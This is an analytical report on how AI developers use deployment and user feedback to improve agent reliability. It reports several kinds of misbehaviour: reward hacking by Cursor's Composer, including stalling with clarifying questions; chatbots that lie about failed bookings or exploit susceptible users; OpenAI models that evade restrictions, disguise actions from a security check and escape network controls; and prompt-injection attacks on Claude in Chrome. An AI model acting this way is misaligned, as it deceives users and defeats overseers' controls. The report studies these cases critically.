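Here J is the expected reward, and E is an average over puzzles and the model's plans. Each plan becomes more likely in proportion to its reward. Wrong plans have R = 0, so they drop out of the average. The remaining terms move the model in exactly the same direction as ordinary training on correct plans, but the step size is multiplied by the share of plans that were correct. A further proof covers plans from earlier generations, which are weighted differently because the current model might not have produced them as often.

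So a company that trains on the answers users chose to keep is doing reinforcement learning, even if it doesn't intend to, with the users' reasons for keeping them as the reward. Corrêa and colleagues warn that such a reward is hard to inspect or control and could work against a model's safety training. Biases in the checking could also build up over generations. The reward in their experiment was harmless because the program accepted only correct plans, but users may keep an answer because it is short, flattering, or wrong but convincing.

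A rejected output contributes zero to the formula, whether the agent stalled or deleted a customer's files. Training on successes therefore makes failures less likely overall, but it doesn't specifically discourage the most harmful ones.

### Written advice from earlier runs

An agent can also learn from earlier attempts without retraining. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested this on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. They ran each agent several times on every task and had a language model turn the successes and failures into a written plan. The agent followed this plan in its next attempts, and the researchers then revised the plan once more. The table shows how often an agent succeeded on all three attempts at a task.

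| Agent | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 61.8% | 65.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 63.2% | 66.2% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 38.2% | 43.5% | 42.4% |

Some tasks are much harder than others, so the researchers compared each task with itself, using two paired tests. McNemar's test looks only at tasks whose status changed. It counts the tasks that an agent began to solve every time (b) and those that it stopped solving every time (c), and computes

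χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If the plans made no difference, b and c should be roughly equal, and χ² would exceed 3.84 about one time in 20. For example, if 40 tasks improved and 13 got worse, χ² would be 13.8, which is strong evidence of a real gain. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also detects smaller changes, such as from one success in three to two in three. It ranks the tasks by how much their number of successes changed, then checks whether the improvements outweigh the declines by more than expected from chance.

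GPT-5 gained a net 27 tasks over two rounds, which was significant on both tests. Claude lost a net 15 tasks in the first round, also significant on both, and then returned to about where it began. Kimi gained 19 tasks in the first round, which was significant on McNemar's test, but its smaller overall gain after the second round was not.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect that Claude did worse because it prefers to solve tasks by writing code. Code can change a computer in ways that the model reviewing the runs struggled to detect, so the reviewer's feedback was incomplete. If that is right, the problem was in diagnosing what went wrong, even though the researchers had told the reviewer which runs had actually failed. A company relying on users' complaints would have less information than the reviewer had.

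Telling the agent what it had misunderstood helped more than the plans did. In another part of the study, a simulated user explained what was wrong after each failed attempt and let the agent try again, up to five times. When agents started from the original instructions, the share of tasks they completed every time rose from 45 to 63 per cent for GPT-5, from 61 to 71 per cent for Claude and from 36 to 63 per cent for Kimi. However, the simulated user could use the benchmark's scoring, and a retry on a benchmark harms nobody.

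### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, trains models on the behaviour of its paying customers. It first applied the method to Tab, a model that suggests code as a programmer types. The new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If both figures are relative to the old version, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was mostly fewer unwanted suggestions.

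By 2026 Cursor was using the method for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' interactions with the current version and converts the users' responses into rewards. It then updates the model, runs tests to catch regressions and releases the new version.

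Cursor measured the effect with an A/B test, which compares two versions on different users. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies, and delays fell by 10.3 per cent. These gains on real work are believable, but Cursor gives no sample size or margin of error, and small changes like these could partly be noise. Edit survival is a better measure than user approval because people tend to rewrite bad code, though a security hole can survive for years if nobody notices it.

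Composer also learned to exploit the reward by raising its score without doing what the score was meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer sent an invalid command to a tool. Discarded examples couldn't lower the score, so Composer learned to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed in its monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits, and changed the reward.

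The clarifying questions show how hard it is to reward caution correctly. Confirmations like Operator's can protect users, but an agent that asks too often may just be avoiding work it could get wrong, and a count of edits doesn't show whether a question protects the user or avoids work.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is easier to catch in real use than in simulation, because people trying to get work done won't put up with it, so each attempt serves as "a bug report". This is convincing for hacks that annoy users, as both of Composer's probably did, but users are unlikely to report a hack that pleases them. Composer also usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a bug that crashes a customer's website the following month comes too late to affect the reward for that edit. Cursor expects feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but clearer, because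 users will be judging a finished result.

### Hearts and return visits at Meta

Meta has run some of the largest published trials of training on user feedback, though on chatbots, not agents that spend money or delete files. Users of its assistant can attach a heart to a message, and do so for about one message in 1,000. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which responses would get a heart. They then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in how much weight these predictions had alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

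In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, a moderate weight increased hearts by 9.7 per cent and a high weight by 28 per cent, or about 280 extra hearts per million messages. Helpfulness scores fell by about 4 per cent with the moderate weight and 16 per cent with the high weight, and safety scores fell with both. People often leave a heart when a conversation ends, and the high-weight version exploited this by including "bye" in 2.8 per cent of its responses, up from 0.7 per cent. It sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish.

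Across ten versions of the assistant, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. But Han and colleagues found that the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. A company could therefore predict closely how much users will like the next version of its assistant and still not know whether that version is more accurate.

Meta's longest trial was of AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15 successive versions, eight of them deployed after the public launch. Meta tested each of those eight for a week on randomly chosen users, and seven increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8 per cent in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4 per cent in how much active users did with them.

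Version 12 was the exception. Meta's reward model scored it above the previous version on 70.7 per cent of prompts from real users, but active users engaged with the characters 2.9 per cent less. Training had led the model to produce kinds of responses that the reward model couldn't score reliably. The team now treats a preference rate above 65 per cent as a warning sign.

One of the team's comparisons nearly isolates the value of recent use. The researchers trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with older versions. The copy trained on newer prompts did 10.6 per cent better on the amount of use and 1.6 per cent better on its regularity. The team also found in user traffic that characters often answered Hindi speakers in English. They traced part of the problem to a reward model that favoured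 English, added corrective examples, and cut the failure rate from 75 to 1.5 per cent on a difficult test set. The team was able to go all the way from finding this failure in use to correcting it, partly because a reply in the wrong language is easy to spot.

Some of the improvement came before the public launch, when the team relied mainly on paid annotators and internal testing rather than public users. In that period, the rate at which characters broke their instructions fell from 26.6 to 7.5 per cent. Engagement is also an ambiguous goal, since people may talk to a character more because they enjoy it or because they have become dependent on it.

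After studying their users' reactions, Nie and colleagues decided to use predicted thumbs-ups only to help choose training examples, not directly as a reward. Users often gave no thumbs-up after a helpful clarifying question but gave one at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Rewarding predicted thumbs-ups would therefore have encouraged flattery, the kind of behaviour that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025.

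The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a video recommender, argues instead that users' real behaviour is harder to game than a model's prediction of it. In its A/B test, training on direct signals from users raised watch time by 0.61 per cent, against 0.54 per cent with a reward model. Direct signals remove prediction as a source of error, but they don't help if watching more videos is bad for the viewer.

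### Failures that users cannot see

Before Meta published the results of its trials, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) had shown that training a chatbot on users' approval could teach it to manipulate and deceive them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot, on ratings from users simulated by language models. In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error. The user saw only the chatbot's messages and tended to give a poor rating if it admitted the error. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

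These users could not see what the tool had done, as is normal when someone delegates a task to an agent, so even users who weren't gullible could be misled. Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

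In a scenario resembling therapy, only 2 per cent of the simulated users were susceptible, meaning they would reward the chatbot when it encouraged behaviour such as drug use. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from details of their background and encouraged the behaviour, while giving the other 98 per cent appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity found no difference from the original model. Adding safety examples to the training data didn't help much, even when they made up three quarters of it.

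The researchers chose scenarios likely to produce manipulation and described the susceptible users as gullible or over-dependent, so a sceptic could object that they built the result into their simulation. However, the effect also appeared without that explicit description. The experiment shows that this training method can produce a chatbot that identifies and exploits a small group of susceptible users, if such a group exists. It doesn't measure how many real people would reward a chatbot for harming them.

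Later work with real users supports part of this. Han and colleagues found reward hacking in a live product, though an unwanted goodbye is far milder than encouraging drug use. The increase in hearts was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Vulnerable people are likely to have these kinds of conversations, but the trial didn't measure whether the assistant treated them differently.

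Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, ran an automated classifier on more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. The classifier flagged those in which Claude might distort a person's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or script their personal decisions. Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

The ratings differed when there were signs that harm had actually occurred. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and regretted it. They rated these conversations well below average. Users who had adopted false beliefs gave above-average ratings, and most of them showed no regret. A company that trained on the ratings would learn something from the messages people regretted, but it would also reward the model for conversations in which users adopted false beliefs.

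This evidence is observational. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores responses for use in training. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. When they used it to choose among up to 32 responses to prompts designed to bring out the problem, harmful responses became neither much more nor much less common. Companies that process feedback this way may avoid the worst effects of raw ratings without correcting the problem.

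### Outcomes, approval and late harm

Training on user behaviour works best when the signal records whether the task succeeded. Corrêa and colleagues used a program to check every plan, and Cursor could see whether users kept its edits. Hearts and thumbs-ups record approval, which is a good substitute only if the user can tell whether the agent did the job properly. A programmer can tell straight away when code won't run, but someone whose agent says it has booked a flight may have no way to check.

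The booking agent described earlier buys a ticket for the wrong date once in 1,000 bookings, or 1,000 times in a million. If its maker trained it on ratings, and users rated one booking in 1,000, about as often as Meta's users leave hearts, about one of those 1,000 wrong tickets would get a rating. That rating would probably be positive if the user gave it on the day of booking and found the mistake weeks later at the airport.

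The company would learn more by waiting. It could match each booking with any later changes, refunds or payment disputes, and so count many wrong tickets that nobody had rated. It could also weight each error by the money lost, so that a $50,000 loss counted 250 times as much as a $200 one, whereas a yes-or-no reward treats them alike. But waiting would slow the training cycle. Cursor's cycle takes five hours, while a flight booked in January may not depart until June, by which time the company will probably have replaced the model.

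Some harms never appear in user data, however long a company waits. A person whose chatbot has confirmed a delusion doesn't ask for a refund, and a stranger who receives a misdirected email has no account to rate the agent from. To learn about such cases, a company has to investigate a sample of completed tasks, whether or not anyone complained. This is much more expensive than collecting ratings, because no program can check a message to a relative the way it can check a plan for stacking blocks.

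## What companies report from limited releases

A company that opens an agent to a small group can inspect the completed tasks without waiting for complaints. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have both published accounts of doing this, and these are the best evidence AI companies offer for learning from early use. However, the companies are describing their own products, and they decide which incidents to include and when to stop counting them. Their accounts are good evidence that realistic use reveals faults that tests miss, but weaker evidence that the repairs worked. Employees, hired testers or a simulation often found the important faults before a customer could.

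### A model for staff only

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and let a limited number of staff use it under monitoring. When it met a restriction, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models usually gave up and returned to the user. This persistence led to kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had not covered.

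In one case, OpenAI told the model to report its results only on the company's internal Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on asked participants to post theirs on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spending an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access and then posting its results. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was doing to get past the check. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so approving actions one at a time was not enough of a safeguard.

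OpenAI quickly withdrew the GitHub post, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The post contained a useful training technique, so little harm came of it. Withdrawing it would have been just as ineffective if it had contained a customer's data.

OpenAI takes the episode as support for iterative deployment, but the GitHub incident happened during an internal evaluation. That evaluation measured how well the model could train a small language model and wasn't designed to detect unauthorised publication. So the incident supports the narrower conclusion that long, realistic tasks reveal faults that tests for known faults miss. Those tasks can come from benchmarks or staff as well as customers.

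After these incidents, OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, and trained this one to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. The finding about forgotten instructions is especially useful because it identifies a cause that engineers can work on.

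OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of its unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. This test has the same weakness as the test of Operator's injection monitor, because the engineers had designed the safeguards with these incidents in mind. OpenAI also notes that the model didn't always repeat its earlier misbehaviour, because of randomness and because the situations were imperfectly reconstructed.

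One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before it ran. OpenAI seems to have graded it by what happened, but a company that wants to learn from near-misses should consider the harm they would have caused with slightly worse luck.

OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks that followed. It didn't give the number of sessions before or after the changes. If staff had run 600 long sessions in those weeks, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of serious circumvention at 1 in 200, which isn't very reassuring for a model that can work for days. A reader also can't tell whether the model now misbehaves less or the monitor interrupts it more often. OpenAI wrote in *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, that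 "We cannot claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it." It says that improving on the new tests led to safer behaviour in actual use, which a defender of iterative deployment needs to show, but it published no figures for this.

The assurance also applies only to staff use of this model. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safety measures, describes a much more serious incident in early July, about two weeks before OpenAI published the assurance. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, the company's models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. Keeping a model from customers therefore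 doesn't guarantee that its failures will harm only the developer.

The staff trial is good evidence that watching a small group closely can reveal new kinds of failure, and it shows a company going through every step of the learning loop. It is weak evidence that the model became more reliable, because it is an anecdote with a short follow-up.

### Attacks on Claude for Chrome

Anthropic has published far more numbers about its browser agent. Claude for Chrome, now called Claude in Chrome, is a browser extension that can click, type and fill in forms using the user's existing logins. Anthropic opened it to a pilot group of 1,000 subscribers in August 2025. Its main worry was prompt injection, such as a hidden instruction in an email telling Claude to forward the user's other emails to an attacker.

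Before the pilot, Anthropic tried 123 attacks on its agent, Claude, while it worked without asking for approval, and 23.6 per cent succeeded. Adding safeguards cut this to 11.2 per cent, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Users could control which sites Claude could access, and Claude asked before publishing, buying or sharing personal data. Anthropic also blocked some high-risk kinds of site. Willison (2025) called 11.2 per cent "a catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble imagining when such an agent would be a good idea without complete protection. Anthropic did not recommend the unsupervised mode that produced this figure, and users who kept the default had some further protection. Anthropic made the improvement before the pilot began, so the pilot did not contribute to it.

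In November 2025 Anthropic tested an improved version of its Chrome extension, running Claude Opus 4.5 with the latest safeguards, against an automated attacker that tried and combined many known techniques. About 1 per cent of the attacks succeeded. A later Anthropic help page reports a rate below 0.08 per cent for Opus 4.8 in internal tests. *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, Anthropic's 2026 announcement opening the extension to every paying subscriber, also reports results from a harder test in which professional red-teamers supplied the attacks.

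| Test | Model and safeguards | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 123 attacks, August 2025 | Pilot version, no safeguards | 23.6% |
| 123 attacks, August 2025 | Pilot version, first safeguards | 11.2% |
| Automated attacker, November 2025 | Opus 4.5, improved safeguards | about 1% |
| Internal test of known techniques | Opus 4.8, later safeguards | under 0.08% |
| Red-teamers' attacks, 2026 | Opus 4.5, no safeguards | 17.6% |
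| Red-teamers' attacks, 2026 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 safeguards | 16.7% |
| Red-teamers' attacks, 2026 | Opus 5, no safeguards | 3.8% |
| Red-teamers' attacks, 2026 | Opus 5, latest safeguards | 0% |
| Red-teamers' attacks, 2026 | Fable 5, latest safeguards | 0.3% |

Opus 4.5 scored much worse at resisting attacks in 2026 than in November 2025, mainly because the test had changed. With the strongest safeguards available in November, it had resisted about 99 attacks in 100. When red-teamers brought better attacks, roughly one in six of those that reached the model succeeded. The November safeguards included "probes", programs that scan a web page for planted instructions before Claude acts on it. Against the new attacks, they lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point. Outside attackers can also invent new methods, so resistance to last year's attacks gives limited protection.

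Comparisons within the 2026 test are more informative. Opus 5 alone let through less than a quarter as many attacks as Opus 4.5, and the latest safeguards stopped the rest. They include a classifier, a program that compares each action Claude is about to take with what the user asked for. Anthropic reports percentages but not the number of attacks, so readers can't calculate how high the true success rate could be when none succeeded in the test. Anthropic also adds successful attacks to a library it uses to train later models, and doesn't say whether it kept the test's attacks out of that library. If it didn't, part of the improvement may come from training on similar attacks.

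It is hard to tell how much the pilot contributed. Anthropic says that the attacks in its library come from automated attackers inside the company, outside red-teamers and monitoring of real use, but gives no breakdown. The first round of safeguards came before the pilot, and hired red-teamers supplied the attacks for the latest test. Real use may have provided some important attacks that nobody at the company would have thought of. Unlike a laboratory test, a pilot can also show how many planted instructions users encounter per thousand sessions and how many of those succeed, but the announcement includes neither number.

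All these figures concern deliberate attacks, not ordinary mistakes such as Claude filling in the wrong date on a form. That gap matters more now because the extension no longer asks the user to approve actions that the new classifier classifies as safe, unless the user switches this off. Reducing the number of approvals was reasonable if people were clicking "yes" without reading, but an ordinary mistake, such as booking the right flight on the wrong day, can match the user's request closely enough to pass the classifier.

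Anthropic's results are fairly strong evidence that the browser agent became harder to attack, because the 2026 test compares old and new models on the same attacks. But they provide little evidence that pilot users were the reason.

### A shop in the office

Anthropic has also given an agent real money while limiting what it could lose. In Project Vend, Claude managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, ran the project with Anthropic and did the physical work. Most customers were Anthropic employees, and the project covered any losses.

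In the first phase, which Anthropic described in June 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month and lost money. Staff talked it into discount codes and free items. It bought metal cubes after an employee asked for one as a joke, then sold them at a loss. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also turned down easy profits, such as an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost about $15. A test of whether a model can do arithmetic or look up a supplier would have revealed few of these mistakes, because most began with a customer asking for something unreasonable.

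Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. It had moved Claudius to newer models, first Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, given it better tools for tracking customers, stock and costs, and added a second agent as chief executive. The shop mostly stopped having loss-making weeks, even as it expanded to more locations. Anthropic thought the chief executive had helped little, and that a rule requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before making an offer had helped more.

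Profit is a good measure here because it covers every sale, including those nobody complained about. But Anthropic changed the models, the tools and the procedures during the same period and had no unchanged shop for comparison. The rule about checking prices addressed something the first phase had revealed, though newer models might have stopped most of the losses without it.

When journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* got a similar machine for their newsroom in late 2025, they persuaded it to give away its stock, including a PlayStation 5. Anthropic's staff had already spent months trying to get free things from Claudius, but the new group still found ways to bankrupt it. This supports testing with outsiders, and doing so where failures can cause only small losses.

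### Replaying old conversations

A company can also learn from past users without exposing new ones to an unfinished model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes Deployment Simulation. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's response from each and has the unreleased model write a new one. OpenAI then checks the new responses for unwanted behaviour, such as lying about tools or producing banned sexual content, and uses the share of bad responses as its forecast of how often the model will misbehave after release.

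To test the method, OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with models from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4. It included only users who allowed the company to use their data for improving models, and first removed details that could identify them. OpenAI registered its forecasts for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour in advance for GPT-5.4, but made its forecasts for the other models in retrospect. The advance forecasts make the study unusually good evidence by the standards of company reports, since OpenAI couldn't adjust them once it knew the results.

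OpenAI scored each forecast by its multiplicative error. If the real rate is p and the forecast is q, this is

error = max(p/q, q/p)

The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour occurred 10 times in 100,000 responses, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.67. The worst forecasts were wrong by a factor of roughly ten. The Decoder reported that the method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common 92 per cent of the time.

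OpenAI compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used the difficult test prompts that the company already relied on for launch decisions, and the other assumed that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. The simulation did much better than both on behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI focused on these because large changes matter most to release decisions. For every other behaviour, the assumption of no change is by definition wrong by a factor of less than 1.5, so the simulation can improve on it only slightly. A company doesn't know in advance which behaviours will change.

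The simulation would also have revealed a fault that nobody was looking for. GPT-5.1 tended to use a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a web search. OpenAI identified no other new kind of misbehaviour in the ChatGPT traffic it studied. One success in one attempt is encouraging, but by Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a track record, an observer who began with no opinion should give the method only a two in three chance of catching the next new kind.

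Models may behave better when they recognise a test, which is less likely with the simulation than with traditional tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into real and test ones, it labelled as tests 5.4 per cent of real conversations, 5.1 per cent of simulated ones and close to 100 per cent of traditional tests.

Agents are harder to simulate, because replaying a task with real tools could delete a file or send an email. OpenAI had another language model imitate the tools, and gave it the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and a database of earlier tool responses. With these aids, the simulated sessions' success rate against a program that tried to tell them from real ones rose from 11.6 to 49.5 per cent, where 50 would mean that the program could only guess. OpenAI then used 120,000 sessions in which employees had worked with GPT-5.4 to forecast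 how agents built on GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company. As a check, it ran GPT-5.4 on the same model's old sessions and got almost the same rates of misbehaviour as in real use. Its tests before deployment, which put nobody's files at risk, found GPT-5.5 more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

The method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A fault at that rate would occur 5,000 times a day in a service that handles a billion messages daily. The simulation also relies on old conversations, and people may ask a more capable model for different things. For ChatGPT, it covers only a single response, so it would miss harm that builds up over a long exchange. Some of the checks depend on reading the model's written reasoning and would stop working if future models reasoned less openly. OpenAI therefore recommends the simulation as an addition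 to red-teaming and other tests, especially for rare and severe risks.

The booking agent's failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is well above the limit, so a company could test it by replaying past requests. It would expect five wrong dates in 5,000 replays, and nobody would pay for a ticket. The simulation might not be able to confirm that a repair had halved the rate, because a factor of two isn't much larger than the method's typical error. Replaying the same requests through both versions would cancel some of that error and avoid most of the harm of verifying a fix with real customers. The company would still depend on the imitation airline site behaving like the real one.

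### The release OpenAI stopped

In September 2026 OpenAI found serious faults in a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before any customer had used it. The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October, but dropped this plan after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it was more deceptive with users about what it had or hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to proceed without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools or services even when this might be unsafe.

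News reports differed on whether OpenAI had cancelled the model or postponed it. Zeff wrote that the company was scrapping the release and would work on the safety of future models. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called it a delay and quoted Jain as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, reported that OpenAI had launched the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, earlier the same month. So the newer, more capable model was less reliable in ways that matter to anyone who gives it a task, even though OpenAI had been learning from deployed agents for more than a year and a half.

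Users would have had trouble finding the first of these faults. In Williams and colleagues' study, simulated users tended to reward a chatbot for hiding a failed booking. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra to a small group and trained it on their ratings, the training might have made the deception worse. Researchers inside the company, however, could compare the model's account of what it did with a record of its actions.

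OpenAI's decision to give up the launch is strong evidence that internal testing can find serious faults. It is more persuasive than a post praising the company's own methods, because giving up a launch costs revenue and gives competitors an opening. The timing could raise doubts, since the announcement came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was under pressure over misbehaving agents. OpenAI also hasn't said how much worse the model scored or what score would have been good enough. Nor does the decision show how many faults internal testing misses, and GPT-5.6 deleted some users' files even though OpenAI had tested it before release.

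The tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra may have been based partly on earlier use of the long-running model. That model had also gone beyond what staff had authorised, and OpenAI had turned those incidents into new tests only a few months before. If those tests caught GPT-6.1 Astra, this would be the clearest success yet for learning from a limited release, in this case a release to employees. OpenAI has not published any such connection, so it remains a guess.

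### Reviews between stages

日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's process, set out in *Managing frontier AI risk*, includes a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before staff use the model and again before release. If the evidence isn't good enough, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

OpenAI relies on different protections at each stage. During research, it doesn't count on the model behaving well, so it trains the model without internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Once staff start using a model for everyday work, the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack and source code, which OpenAI describes as a large change in risk. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model gets around restrictions, and it replays records of past work in Codex to see how the model tends to behave. Before release, it runs more tests and reviews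 warnings from the monitoring of staff use. For the most capable models, it also brings in outside testers.

OpenAI learned from an incident at the research stage on 20 September, when an agent in training used a fault in a network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but stopping the work took another two and a half hours. The company then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks at two independent points in the network. It has also built a central control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This system addresses the delay in stopping the work, and engineers can test it at any time by giving the order and timing the result, which is much easier than showing that a model's behaviour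 has improved.

These reviews are closer to a staged rollout in the strict sense than Operator's preview was, because a model has to pass them before it reaches more people. How much protection they give depends on the standard of evidence. In September, OpenAI called full safety cases, the structured arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI.

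After release, AI agents and human reviewers look for signs of misuse in cyberattacks or biological weapons, attempts to copy the model, and misbehaviour by the model. They can connect evidence from several accounts, which no single user could do. These priorities are sensible for a company worried about catastrophe, but an ordinary failure, such as a reminder set for the wrong day, is unlikely to trigger an investigation. For those failures, the company still depends mostly on users noticing and complaining.

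### What outside users add

Staff are convenient testers. They have agreed to use an unfinished product as part of their job, they know where to report problems, and the company can see what happens on its own systems. But employees of an AI company are mostly technical and use agents largely for work. They probably don't ask a company-monitored agent to settle a dispute with a landlord or write to an estranged sister, so the company will learn little from a staff trial about harm to relationships. It could pay outsiders to try such tasks with invented relatives and play money, but they would have less reason to notice a subtly wrong message than someone writing to a real sister.

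OpenAI's simulation gives a rough idea of what a company gains from recent data on its own users. OpenAI repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The average multiplicative error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. Recent private data made the forecasts more accurate, but anyone could have made a useful forecast from the public collection. This comparison covers only chatbots, and there may be no equally large public collection of agents' tasks.

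Because the data is private, outsiders also have to rely on the company's word. In a companion post, OpenAI acknowledges that independent researchers generally can't see the conversations that provide the most informative evidence. These researchers can test a finished model with public data, but they can't check whether the company's forecast was right.

Small previews are no better than Deployment Simulation at finding very rare faults. The simulation can detect faults as rare as one case in 200,000. At that rate, the earlier preview of 1,000 users would take 40 weeks to produce one expected failure, while the simulation can process 200,000 cases without harming anyone. Outside users are most useful for finding faults that are common among people unlike the company's staff, such as the booking agent's trouble with wheelchair assistance. Once a company knows of such a group, it can recruit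 a few hundred people from it to make practice bookings with the payment step disconnected.

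## Measurements of agent reliability in tests and in use

Agents have become more reliable since 2024, though on several measures their reliability has improved much less than their capabilities. It is harder to say how much of the improvement in reliability came from early users. Outside researchers can give every model the same tasks, so their results are easier to compare than company reports, but they can't see what went into a model's training.

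### Four parts of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They divided reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, drawing on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task under the same conditions. If it succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

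C = (2p − 1)²

and the researchers average this over all tasks. Suppose an agent handles ten refund requests, five times each, and gets 60 per cent of the decisions right. If it always gets the same six requests right and the same four wrong, its consistency is 1. If it gets every request right three times out of five, its consistency is 0.04, and whether a customer gets the money is largely luck.

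Robustness is whether an agent keeps working when conditions change, for example when a tool fails or a user words a request differently. The researchers divide the agent's success rate under changed conditions by its usual success rate. An agent whose success rate drops from 80 to 60 per cent when users rephrase their requests scores 0.75.

An agent is predictable if its user can tell from its stated confidence when to expect a failure. One measure is the Brier score, defined here as 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten and always states 90 per cent confidence scores 0.91. If it instead stated 95 per cent on its successes and 30 per cent on its failures, it would score 0.99, and its user would know which results to check.

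Safety, in this narrow sense, combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm results. The score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations, where 1 is the most severe. An agent that does moderate harm (0.5) in one task in 50 scores 0.99, the same as an agent that does the worst kind of harm (1) in one task in 100. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster.

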